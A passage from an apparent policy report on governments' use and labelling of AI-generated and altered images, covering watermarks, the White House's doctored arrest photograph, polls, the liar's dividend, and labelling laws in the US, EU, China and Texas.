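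A hidden watermark is harder to lose because it is a pattern in the picture itself, too faint to see but readable by software. Google's SynthID adds one to pictures that Google's AI tools generate, and reporters looked for one in the White House's altered arrest photograph. The pattern usually survives a screenshot, although heavy editing can damage it. A SynthID mark is good evidence that Google's AI made or edited the picture, but its absence proves little because the picture may come from a tool that adds no mark. People may therefore wrongly take a missing watermark, like a missing label, as a sign that a picture is real.

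Watermarks can also protect genuine photographs. *Content Credentials*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies abroad, describes "Durable Content Credentials", which combine the signed record with a watermark and a fingerprint that software computes from how the picture looks. If a platform strips the record, a checker can use the watermark or fingerprint to find a stored copy. This works only if the signer keeps the records available and the reader has a tool that looks for them.

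Signing some pictures also casts doubt on the rest. Suppose 20% of the pictures that seem to come from a ministry are fakes and the ministry's signature survives on half of the genuine ones. Of 1,000 pictures, 400 carry a signature, and the other 600 include all 200 fakes, so an unsigned picture has a 33% chance of being fake, up from 20%. The added doubt is justified on average, but it also falls on genuine pictures, including those that predate signing and those that lost their signature on a platform. A ministry that starts signing needs to sign nearly everything and tell people where to find the signed originals.

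### Governments that sign their own media

Few governments are known to mark their official content as authentic, and the clearest examples are American. The US Embassy in Guinea ran a pilot after people counterfeited its content several times. Staff used a tool from the company Digimarc to add both Content Credentials and a watermark before posting, according to *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks*, an interview published by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes Content Credentials. Guineans get much of their news from Facebook and other social networks, which strip the credentials, so the watermark was more likely to reach them. The embassy also wanted a tool that people could use to check content themselves.

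Arizona's Secretary of State has also published digitally signed photographs, which his office took with Microsoft's tools, so that voters can recognise its genuine material. Truepic, which sells this technology, says in *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* that valid credentials assure voters the content is authentic. The credentials show only that the office published the picture and that nobody has changed it since. That may be enough for an election office worried about impostors, but it would not reassure a voter who distrusts the office itself.

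The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada also attach credentials to some of their media, but they are public broadcasters with editorial independence, so this is not official use. Platforms may become less of an obstacle, since C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee. Membership does not oblige a platform to keep credentials in every upload, but an agency can check whether a platform keeps them by posting a signed picture, downloading it and looking for the signature.

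## Invented images and altered photographs on leaders' official accounts

Signing genuine pictures protects a government against impostors but doesn't help when the government itself posts misleading ones. The best documented examples come from the United States. In *The AI president*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) describes Trump's second administration as the first to use AI-generated imagery in everyday White House communication.

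Most of these images are obviously fictional, but a smaller number are altered photographs. Obvious fiction can offend people without misleading them about what happened, whereas an altered photograph can mislead those who don't notice the change and give those who do a reason to doubt the sender's other pictures. Most polls, however, measure only whether people approve of the posts.

### Polls on the invented scenes

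By October 2025, AI videos on Trump's account had shown him wearing a crown, waving a sword while Democratic leaders knelt, and flying a jet that dumped excrement on protesters. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,091 adult US citizens on October 20–22, two days after he posted the jet video. YouGov showed them that video and two earlier ones, one of former president Barack Obama being arrested in the Oval Office and one of an imagined Gaza with a golden statue of Trump. The table gives the percentage who disapproved of Trump posting each video and, in the last column, the percentage of Republicans who approved.

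| Video | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Republicans who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet and protesters | 70 | 96 | 72 | 43 | 42 |
| Obama's arrest | 69 | 95 | 73 | 38 | 48 |
| Gaza | 66 | 93 | 71 | 35 | 45 |

Some of this disapproval has little to do with the particular videos. In the same poll, 53% considered Trump's social media posts usually or always inappropriate, and 62% disapproved of online videos made with AI tools in general, not much below the 70% who disapproved of the video of the president dropping sewage on citizens.

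In April 2026, Trump posted a picture of himself in white and red robes, with one hand on a sick man's forehead and light coming from the other. In a Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos survey of 2,560 adults, reported in Axios' *Poll*, 87% of Americans reacted negatively to his posting an image of himself as Jesus, as did 79% of Republicans and 80% of people who had voted for him in 2024. His account deleted the picture the next morning, and he later told reporters he had thought it showed him as a doctor.

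The two polls worded their questions differently, and YouGov used volunteers from an online panel while Ipsos recruited people by randomly selecting addresses. But the jump from about 40% to 79% among Republicans is too large for these differences alone to explain. The jet video mocked the president's opponents, while the Jesus image offended the religious beliefs of many of his supporters. People seem to object to obviously fictional images and videos mainly because of what they depict and whom they insult, and much less because they were made with AI.

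The same pattern appeared in February 2026, when Trump's account posted a racist video depicting Barack and Michelle Obama as primates. Fortune (2026) reported that veteran Republican senators joined Democrats and civil rights leaders in criticising it, and that the White House removed the post within a day and blamed a staffer. Both deleted posts had upset people in the president's own party. That suggests the practical limit on such posts is supporters' reaction, since Democrats disapproved almost unanimously of the three videos in the YouGov poll anyway.

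### The case for posting them

Officials who defend the posts call them effective. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that the account posts memes "to effectively communicate our message". YouGov's figures give this some support. Only 22% of Americans follow Trump on any social media platform, yet 36% had seen the jet video within four days. A press release about the same protests is unlikely to have reached as many people.

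Many supporters also enjoy the videos. Republicans chose "funny" more often than any other word to describe the jet video, with 43% picking it, compared with 21% of all adults. Obviously fictional images also have a long history in political cartoons, and a cartoon of the president in a crown is not a claim that he was crowned.

The jet video reached more opponents than supporters, probably because critics and news programmes passed it on. Half of Democrats had seen it, compared with 30% of Republicans, and even among Republicans, as many disapproved as approved. Publicity of this kind may suit a politician who wants to dominate the news, but it is a poor way for a government to inform or persuade the people it serves.

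An obviously invented image can also carry a serious message. In January 2026 Trump posted an AI picture of himself holding an American flag in Greenland, with Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio beside him. Viewers could take it as a statement about who should own the island without believing that the three men had been there. Because that claim was real, a viewer in Denmark or Greenland would have reason to take the picture more seriously than a joke.

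Ukraine's foreign ministry has used an invented figure with much less room for confusion. In May 2024 it introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson who reads out consular announcements that ministry staff have written. The ministry said that she was artificial and that her videos would carry a QR code linking to the written statement on its website, so that people could spot counterfeits.

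### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

The clearest case of an altered photograph began on the morning of January 22, 2026, when Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a picture on X of an officer leading away Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP. Federal agents had arrested Levy Armstrong over a protest during a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. The protesters had chosen the church because a local official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) apparently serves there as a pastor. In the picture Noem posted, Levy Armstrong's expression is neutral.

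About half an hour later, the White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, but with Levy Armstrong looking distressed and tears running down her face. Text on the picture called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". Vance reposted the altered version, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* reported that image-search tools found no earlier copy, so the White House account was probably the first to publish it. Her lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she was calm and did not cry.

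The picture had no mark showing that it had been altered, and NOTUS noted that the change was apparent only next to the other version. People caught it quickly because Noem, a member of the same administration, had already posted the original. Without her post, critics would have had only the word of Levy Armstrong and her lawyer against a realistic picture from the White House.

The Intercept checked the picture for SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, and the first result indicated that someone had altered it with Google's AI. The reporters tested again at Google's request and got inconsistent results, and one later test classified the crying picture as authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy, and The Intercept changed its article and headline on January 24. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that AI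 had probably made the edit but that it was not clear how.

Only the tool used to alter the photograph is uncertain. Comparing the two photographs establishes that someone changed her face, and the false impression would be just as serious if a person had painted the tears by hand. The uncertainty still shows the danger of basing an accusation on a detector alone. If the watermark had been the only evidence, the White House could have cited the later result and said that the picture was real.

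CBS News asked the White House press office about the alteration. In reply it got only a link to something Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, had written on X, calling the picture a meme. "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue," he wrote. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that this looked like an attempt to shield the picture from criticism by presenting it as a joke, like the administration's earlier cartoons (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*).

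Rand's reading suggests that the two kinds of post are connected. After a long run of obvious cartoons, an office can excuse a realistic post by claiming that everyone knows the account jokes. But that excuse depends on readers recognizing the joke. Nothing in the altered photograph was absurd, since people under arrest do sometimes cry, and the text around it repeated the government's real accusations. Calling it a meme afterwards did not correct the belief of anyone who had already scrolled past.

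Levy Armstrong was also a defendant, which raises a problem that cartoons of politicians do not. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, said that the picture would prejudice possible jurors. The Intercept put the question to two defence lawyers, whose expectations differed:

- Jeffrey Lichtman thought some people might read the tears as a sign of guilt. He said he would try to use the picture as evidence that the prosecution was political, since it came from the White House and the White House controls the attorney general.

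- Ron Kuby said he would work to stop anyone repeating it, but expected no judge to dismiss the charges or impose a meaningful penalty because of it. In his view the real outrage was the federal prosecution of what he called a simple disorderly conduct case.

Both were guessing within days of the arrest. Kuby's forecast about dismissal seems more realistic, because a court can usually deal with publicity by questioning jurors. But questioning jurors does little for her reputation among everyone else who saw the picture.

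The doctored arrest picture affected the credibility of other official pictures almost at once. In its reply to NOTUS, the White House also said that photographs of ICE detainees, which Trump had shown to reporters that Monday, were not digitally altered. Those photographs may well be genuine, but the only support the White House offered was its own word, which it had just weakened by posting the doctored picture. Farid told CBS News that such posts make it harder for the public to trust anything the White House shares.

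### What people say about altered content

YouGov's *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026) surveyed 2,255 adult US citizens from February 2 to 5, starting eleven days after the arrest. Each person judged a random 20 of 40 things a US president might do. One of the 40 was "posting content about real events that has been altered by AI".

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
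| All adults | 10% | 74% | 16% |
| Democrats | 4% | 91% | 5% |
| Independents | 6% | 77% | 17% |
| Republicans | 19% | 57% | 24% |

Three actions on the list tied for the highest share of Americans calling them unacceptable, at 74%: posting doctored pictures, withholding disaster aid for political reasons, and banning library books on topics the president opposes. Refusing to obey a Supreme Court order scored 71%. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the results do not show that Americans mind doctored pictures more than defiance of the courts, though it is striking that they rated the two so similarly.

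Republicans were about three times as likely to call altered content unacceptable as acceptable, although they had split roughly evenly over the three videos in October. This suggests that some of the president's supporters distinguish a cartoon from a false record. The comparison is loose because the February question asked about "a U.S. president" without naming one or showing a picture. Respondents could have had a future Democrat in mind, and people often relax a general rule for a leader they like. A Republican who called altered content unacceptable might still not have minded the picture of Levy Armstrong.

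The question also doesn't define "altered." Some people may have thought of invented tears and others of a brightened sky. Those who thought of minor edits would be less likely to object, so the 74% may understate opposition to a change like the one in the arrest photograph.

### Later pictures from 2026

The practice continued despite widespread disapproval. On September 23, 2026, Trump welcomed China's president, Xi Jinping, at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. The next day he posted a picture on Truth Social of himself standing upright and saluting as a B-1 bomber passes overhead. *Trump delte manipuleret billede* (Madsen, 2026), a Danish newspaper article that draws on The Independent, reports that photographs of the ceremony show him grimacing as the plane goes by. He wore gloves at the ceremony, but one seems to be missing in the posted picture. The plane, Xi's appearance and parts of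 the background also differ. *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA* (Artuch, 2026), a fact-check for the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE, concluded that the image had been manipulated with AI.

Reports disagree about who is standing behind Trump in the altered image he posted of Xi Jinping's arrival. Madsen identifies the woman as Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, with her face and clothes changed. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* says she looks like Natalie Harp, a close aide. It also notes that footage shows both first ladies at the welcome, but they are missing from the posted picture, through either editing or cropping. The confusion results from the alteration, since a redrawn face no longer shows who was standing there. Neither Trump nor the White House had commented by September 25, and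 it was still unknown who had made the changes.

Replacing a grimace with a salute is vanity more than propaganda, and it harmed nobody the way the false tears harmed Levy Armstrong. But the picture is presented as a record of a meeting between two heads of state, and people will look for pictures of that meeting for decades. If they find this one without learning that it was altered, they will be wrong about how the president behaved and perhaps about who attended.

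Trump has also posted doubtful pictures of building work, where the picture is the main evidence that something has been done.

- In one post he compared the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool under Obama and under himself. The Daily Beast found that both halves were the same photograph, with identical clouds and identical people walking by. Only the colour of the water differed, and it was bluer on Trump's side.

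- In June 2026 he and the White House posted an image of a golden eagle on the building's Truman Balcony, with the caption "A Golden Gift to the White House for its 250th Birthday Year!" The image was AI-generated, as the file's metadata revealed, according to Henderson (2026), in *Metadata reveals Trump post about 'golden gift' to US*, an article on the left-leaning site AlterNet.

- In October 2026 he posted before-and-after pictures of a White House column. A summary of The Verge's reporting, gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026), says the "restored" picture has more steps on one side of the column than on the other. Neither number matches the "before" picture. Google's detection tool flagged the image as made or edited with OpenAI's software.

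The eagle image falls between the two categories. A viewer could take it for a photograph of a gift already in place or a designer's sketch of a planned one, and a caption such as "artist's impression" would have removed the doubt. The pool picture is an altered record, even though changing the colour of water does not require AI. The column is harder to judge, because workers may really have restored it and someone may only have tidied the photograph. Even then, the picture cannot serve its only purpose, which was to prove that the work had been done.

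Citizens judge governments partly on visible work such as repaired roads and finished schools, and most will never visit the sites. A government that edits its before-and-after pictures therefore loses an easy way to show that it has spent public money well, though no single edited picture matters much.

Research that gen-ai.news reported in the same month found that AI-edited photographs and videos can give people false memories of events and make them more confident in those memories. If news pictures have the same effect, some people who saw the crying photograph could later remember Levy Armstrong in tears, even after learning about the edit.

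### Two apologies

In the summer of 2025, the police department in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photograph on Facebook of drugs and equipment that officers had seized. Readers noticed that the lettering on the packaging was gibberish. The department first insisted that the photograph was real, then admitted that an officer had used ChatGPT to add the department's badge and had not noticed that the tool changed other parts of the picture. The department apologised and invited journalists to see the evidence.

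The Westbrook officer only wanted to add a logo. The case is a useful warning for press offices because an image generator may redraw the whole picture when asked for one small addition. A photograph of seized drugs may also matter in a prosecution, and a defence lawyer could use a published version with invented labels to cast doubt on the evidence.

The best part of the department's response was its invitation to inspect the evidence, which gave people something to rely on besides its word. The denial was the worst part and probably did Westbrook more damage than the edit itself. This is only an inference from the CDC experiment, in which concealment that was later exposed reduced trust in the agency far more than an upfront label did, because nobody surveyed Westbrook's residents.

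An older case, from Britain, is not known to have involved generative AI. In March 2024 Kensington Palace, the office of the Prince and Princess of Wales, released a family photograph with visible editing errors, including a misaligned sleeve. The Associated Press, Reuters, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and others told their clients to stop using it. The princess apologised the next day and said that she sometimes experimented with editing.

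AFP's global news director, Phil Chetwynd, then said on BBC radio that the agency no longer considered the palace a trusted source. This is one of the few cases in which a doctored picture clearly changed how someone treated the sender's later pictures. News agencies check photographs professionally and can quickly raise their standards for one supplier. Ordinary viewers lack the time and tools to do this, so they may react less or begin to doubt everything. The palace still faced closer checks after the princess's prompt, personal apology.

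### The liar's dividend

Fabricated pictures also help people who want to dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend.

Suppose that a share *q* of damaging videos are fakes, and that a politician denies every fake and a fraction *d* of the genuine ones. After a denial, the chance that the video really is fake is:

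*q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*)

If 1% of such videos are fakes and the politician denies all the fakes and half of the genuine videos, a denial raises the chance that a video is fake from 1% to 2%, and a sensible viewer will ignore it. If 20% are fakes, the same denial raises the chance to 33%, which is enough for a loyal supporter to keep doubting the video. The liar's dividend therefore grows as fakes become more common, even if the politician is no more honest than before. It shrinks as the politician denies more of the genuine videos, and a denial from someone who denies every video is no evidence of a fake.

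Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as misinformation in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians. The researchers wrote the politicians' responses and randomly varied which one each participant saw. Some responses claimed that the story was misinformation and that nobody could know what was true. Others blamed opponents for the misinformation and called on supporters to rally round. Comparison groups saw an apology or no response.

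Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician among the politician's own party, the other party and independents. They also worked better than apologising or staying silent. On this evidence, an office has a selfish reason not to follow Westbrook's example.

The claims worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video, and they did not lower people's general trust in the media. They may work better against video now, because the researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was widely available. Viewers who have since seen an AI-generated video of a president flying a jet over protesters know how easy it is to make one, and could be readier to believe that an embarrassing video is fake. Repeating the experiment now would test this.

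The experiments tested statements by individual politicians, not whether a government's own fabrications make its denials more or less believable. Either seems possible. The jet videos remind people that fake videos are easy to make, which increases *q* for everyone. But viewers might also reason that an office that doctors pictures will lie about them, which increases *d* for that office and makes its denials less believable.

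Trump has openly described the tactic of blaming AI. In September 2025, a reporter asked him about a video of someone throwing a bag out of an upper White House window. He said it was probably AI, although his press team had already told journalists that it showed maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI". He may have been joking, but his suggestion about the video was false.

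A government's opponents can use the same tactic against it. In the same week, Trump posted footage of a US strike on a boat that he said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that the footage was AI-generated, citing an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot. Reuters found no evidence of manipulation in its initial checks. The footage was the administration's main public evidence for its account of the strike, and a hostile government could easily call it fake. Each altered picture the White House posts makes that claim a little more plausible.

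An older British experiment suggests that political fakes more often cause doubt than false belief. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 people versions of a fabricated video of Obama, some with an explanation that it was fake and some without. The versions without an explanation made people more uncertain about what they had seen, but no more likely to believe it. People who felt uncertain also reported less trust in news on social media. The video did not come from a government, and the link between uncertainty and trust is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison. Still, the results are what one would expect if official fakes mostly made people more doubtful.

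### Disapproval and trust

Poll respondents judged a post, not the body that sent it, so the disapproval figures of 70%, 74% and 87% do not measure how much trust a government has lost.

About nine in ten white evangelical Protestants reacted negatively to the Jesus image, yet roughly seven in ten still approved of Trump's job performance. At least about six in ten must therefore have disliked the image while approving of his performance (90 + 70 − 100 = 60). Job approval is also different from trust in institutions, and these people may have no particular view of the civil service or the CDC.

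The polls have other limitations as evidence about trust. Nearly two-thirds of YouGov's respondents had not seen the jet video before the pollster showed it to them, so their answers describe how people react when shown it. For the many people who never see such posts, any effect on trust would have to come through news coverage or conversation. Almost all Democrats disapproved, but many of them already had little trust in the administration to lose. The polls also had no comparison group.

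People may not connect a leader's post with government institutions. A picture on Trump's account could lower trust in Trump, the White House press office, the federal government or pictures generally. But a picture of him in a crown seems unlikely to change what people think of the weather service, whether they find it funny or embarrassing. An altered arrest photograph is a more plausible threat to trust in institutions because it concerns law enforcement and looks like the records that agencies routinely publish.

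Only a randomised experiment could distinguish between these possibilities, and nobody appears to have published one in which a government sends an altered photograph. The closest is the CDC experiment, which used a government agency as the sender, but its health posts were genuine and its story about AI was invented. The news and social media experiments used altered pictures, but the senders were publishers or anonymous accounts.

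A useful experiment would randomly assign people to four groups and show them a photograph of a real event. One group would see an agency's genuine photograph, and the other three would see an altered version. Of those three, one would not be told of the change, one would learn of it later from the press, and one would learn of it from the agency, along with an apology. Everyone would then rate another, genuine photograph from the same agency and one from a different agency, before answering the OECD's question about trust in the national government. These ratings would show whether doubt spreads to the agency's other photographs and to other agencies.

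Such a study would need about 7,500 people across four groups. Answers to the OECD's question run from 0 to 10, and if they have a typical standard deviation of about 2.7, detecting a quarter-point drop between two groups takes about 1,900 people in each. Because Republicans and Democrats reacted so differently to the videos, the researchers would want enough people from each party to analyze the parties separately, which would double the total.

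## Laws that require governments to label AI content

No US federal law required the White House to label the altered arrest photograph, but a bill already in Congress would have required it. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, had introduced the Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act, or REAL Act, six weeks earlier, on December 10, 2025. The European Union and China already have labelling rules that cover public bodies. The rules differ most on whether text needs a label after an official has checked it.

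### What the REAL Act would require

The *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would bar federal officials from releasing content made or altered with generative AI without a disclaimer. "Federal official" covers the President, the Vice President and everyone who works for an agency, including the Executive Office of the President. The bill takes its definition of "agency" from an older statute that leaves out Congress and the courts, so members of Congress could keep sending AI-written letters without mentioning AI.

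The disclaimer must be prominent and in plain language. It must state that generative AI made or altered the content, and briefly explain how that was done and what technology was used. Explaining what changed would probably help readers most. "AI added tears to this photograph" is more informative than "AI-generated", which could also describe a cartoon. Explaining the technology could do some harm, since tool names confused some visitors to Canada.ca and detailed notices lowered trust in one news experiment.

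The bill has five exceptions:

- communications not intended for public release;

- classified content, if the agency keeps a summary that meets the labelling rules to go with any unclassified version;

- basic graphics and minor adjustments, such as text overlays, cropping or brightness, that don't materially change the meaning;

- routine text that staff drafted with AI for efficiency and reviewed before publication;

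- posts on an official's personal account that have nothing to do with the official's duties.

The exception for non-public communications covers even letters to individual benefit claimants, because these are not intended for public release. An agency could therefore send claimants AI-written letters that no official had read and never disclose the use of AI.

The duty also depends on the tool used, not on whether the content deceives anyone. Someone who painted false tears onto a photograph by hand would not need to add a disclaimer. The White House could have used this gap in January 2026, because tests for Google's watermark on the arrest photograph gave inconsistent results. The definition of generative AI also covers only systems that work "non-deterministically", meaning that the same request can produce different results. Many image generators can be set to produce the same result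 every time, so a lawyer could argue that the bill does not cover them when used that way, though a court would probably look to the bill's purpose.

### Posts on personal accounts

A post on a personal account escapes the disclaimer only if its subject is also unrelated to the official's duties.

| | Related to official duties | Unrelated to official duties |
|---|---|---|
| Government account | Disclaimer | Disclaimer |
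| Personal account | Disclaimer | No disclaimer |

The altered picture of Xi Jinping's arrival would need a disclaimer even though Trump posted it on Truth Social, because welcoming a foreign leader is part of a president's job. The picture of Trump as pope would need one whatever its subject, because the White House shared it. The image of him as Jesus is harder to classify, but he could probably have posted it without a disclaimer because it was on his own account and showed him healing the sick, which is not part of a president's job.

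The bill doesn't define "official duties", and a president's duties touch nearly every public question, so it's unclear whether the bill would cover the video of a jet dumping excrement on people protesting against his government. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Congressman Bill Foster's *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content* (2025), describes a narrower rule for content published "via official government channels". The bill's wording is better, because a president could avoid the narrower rule by making announcements on a personal account.

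### Retraction, audits and penalties

After a violation, the President, Vice President or agency head must retract the content as far as possible, state publicly that it broke the law and describe what led to its publication. Where appropriate, they must also release a corrected version and try to reach the same audience. The White House responded to the arrest photograph controversy by promising more memes. Had these requirements applied, it would have had to explain to its followers why the photograph was published.

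Under the bill, the duty begins only when the President, the Vice President, an agency head or the Comptroller General finds a violation. The Comptroller General runs the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. For most White House posts, only the President or the Comptroller General can make that finding.

If the Comptroller General or an agency's inspector general finds that an individual broke the rule, the office concerned has 30 days to send Congress and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) a plan to fix the problem. If the office fails to send a plan or follow it, the Comptroller General can issue corrective actions that the office must carry out within another 30 days. That power may not survive a legal challenge. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot give the Comptroller General the job of executing laws, because Congress can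 remove the Comptroller General from office.

The bill's penalties fall mainly on employees, who may face discipline, and contractors, who may lose their contracts. It has no fines and gives citizens no right to sue. Nobody can discipline a president as an employee, so in practice the person most at risk would be the staffer who posted the content, perhaps on instructions.

The President, the Vice President and every agency head must also publish a yearly audit of their own compliance. OMB, which is part of the President's executive office, would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. The disclaimer duty would begin after 90 days, so officials might have to comply for three months before the required wording existed.

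The House sent the bill to its Committee on Oversight and Government Reform on the day it was introduced. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" on August 3, 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Its prospects look poor, since similar state and federal bills have had little success, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan House bill asks agencies to label AI-generated content*. A Senate bill from June 2026, the AI Labeling Act, would place the main duties on AI developers and large platforms, according to *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content* from the Office of Senator John Curtis.

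### The European Union's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is in force and applies to public authorities as well as companies. It distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed, and deployers, which use one. A ministry that makes a picture with a commercial image generator is a deployer. A city that builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name is both a provider and a deployer.

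Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. Deployers must label deep fakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Legally, deep fakes are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. The photorealistic picture of a grateful family in a welfare leaflet would therefore probably need a label, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. Small changes, such as removing a passer-by or correcting colours, usually don't need a label unless they affect what viewers would believe.

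There are three exceptions or lighter rules that matter for governments.

**Satire.** A deep fake in an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work still needs a disclosure, but the deployer can place it where it doesn't spoil the work. The satire must be evident to the people who see it. If a deep fake both informs and entertains, the ordinary labelling rule applies. The guidelines define satire as humour that criticises society, politics, business or public figures, regardless of who makes it, so a head of government who mocks opponents could also use this rule.

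**Human review.** Text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and check the facts. Correcting the spelling doesn't count as review, and the exception no longer applies if AI is used to make substantive changes after approval. The public should be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

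**Law enforcement.** No label is necessary if a law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The Commission's example is an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, issued without human review. Dropping both the label and the review seems questionable here, because a false warning could cause panic and make people doubt later ones. The exception does not clearly cover an AI-generated publicity picture of an arrest, because the picture would not help to investigate a crime.

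The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply. It provides a free icon with the letters "AI", which publishers can combine with the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests, people found the versions with an added word clearer. Signatories must normally put the icon on the picture itself, or display it so that it appears to be there. A label placed this way should survive copying better than a disclaimer in a caption, which the REAL Act would apparently allow. The code encourages signatories to state what AI changed, whereas the REAL Act would require it. The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026.

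Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. An amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, but Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that it left most of Article 50 unchanged. Within that article, it delayed only the requirement that providers add hidden, machine-readable marks to AI output, and systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Deployers do not have to label pictures made before August 2, though the Commission encourages them to.

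Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for EU institutions is €750,000. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, so a national ministry may face a smaller fine than a company, or none.

The law can also apply to governments outside the EU. The guidelines cover deployers in other countries who foresee people in the EU seeing their output, which includes those who post deep fakes on the open internet. On a literal reading, this covers the White House, though a European regulator seems very unlikely to try to fine it.

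### China and Texas

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. AI services must add visible labels to content that could confuse people and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users when a post is or may be AI-generated. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool.

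The measures apply to companies and users in general and set no separate standard for the state. A ministry that posts an AI picture on Weibo therefore seems to have the same duty as any other user. The measures make no exception for satire or for text that a person has reviewed. On paper, this duty is broader than the one in the American bill or Article 50. But the regulator is part of the state, so it may be less willing to act against a ministry than against a company.

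Texas has a much narrower law for public bodies. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, even if that is obvious. This covers a city's chatbot but not pictures the city posts or press releases it drafts with AI. The law needs no exception for content reviewed by a human because it applies only when people interact with AI directly.

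### Four examples

The table applies the American bill, Article 50 and the Chinese measures to four kinds of official content.

| Content | REAL Act (not law) | EU Article 50 | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest photograph altered with AI | Disclaimer that explains the change | Label | Label |
| Obvious joke image | The same full disclaimer | None if nobody would be misled, otherwise a discreet label | Label |
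| Press release drafted by AI and reviewed by staff | None | None, if the review covers the substance and someone takes responsibility | Label |
| Unreviewed chatbot answer | Probably a disclaimer | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Label |

A disclaimer saying the tears were added would have defeated the purpose of the altered arrest photograph, because few people would have been moved by them. Calling the picture a meme would not help under any of the three sets of rules. The REAL Act and the Chinese measures make no exception for jokes, and the picture would not count as evidently satirical under the European rules, because it looked like a news photograph and announced a real arrest.

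The REAL Act has no exception for jokes, so a video of the president wearing a crown and flying a jet would need an explanation of how staff made it and with what technology. That would look absurd and do little about the public's objections, which concern what the videos show. The argument for a label is that some viewers will miss the joke, especially once other accounts have copied the clip. Europe's discreet label works better because it informs those viewers without treating a cartoon like a forged document.

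It is unclear whether the REAL Act covers chatbots. An answer that one person sees may not count as something an official has "published", and an agency could argue that it was never intended for public release. The sponsors presumably meant to cover chatbots, since they said in their announcement that AI text needs a label unless a person has reviewed it. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the Act.

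These rules don't ensure that AI answers are correct. New York's chatbot carried a warning but still gave advice on tips that was illegal to follow. The Commission recommends repeated reminders where people could easily be misled, including in health advice, legal help and complaints, but people need correct answers more than repeated reminders that they come from AI.

### Does the human-review exception fit the evidence?

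The evidence on credibility supports the exception fairly well. Altay and Gilardi found that labels did not detectably reduce credibility when people learned that AI had only polished an article or written a first draft. China's rules have no such exception, so labels can reduce the credibility even of text that officials have planned and corrected.

But the exception covers more than Altay and Gilardi tested. In their study, journalists wrote the article or supplied the sources. Under the exception, an agency could let AI choose the angle and write every word of a release, then have an official approve it. Nobody appears to have tested how the public reacts to learning that an agency has done this. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when people read that a person had checked the AI's work, which suggests that human review does not reassure everyone.

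Exempt text has no label, so readers who learn about the AI use will usually learn it from someone other than the agency. Late disclosure reduced trust in the CDC far more than a label did, but the notice in that experiment described deliberate concealment, and an agency following a public rule could give reporters a better explanation. A general notice listing which kinds of text AI helps to write, and who checks them, would strengthen that explanation. Under Article 50, a public contact is expected for whoever is responsible, which is a small step toward such a notice. The REAL Act would require no public notice about exempt text.

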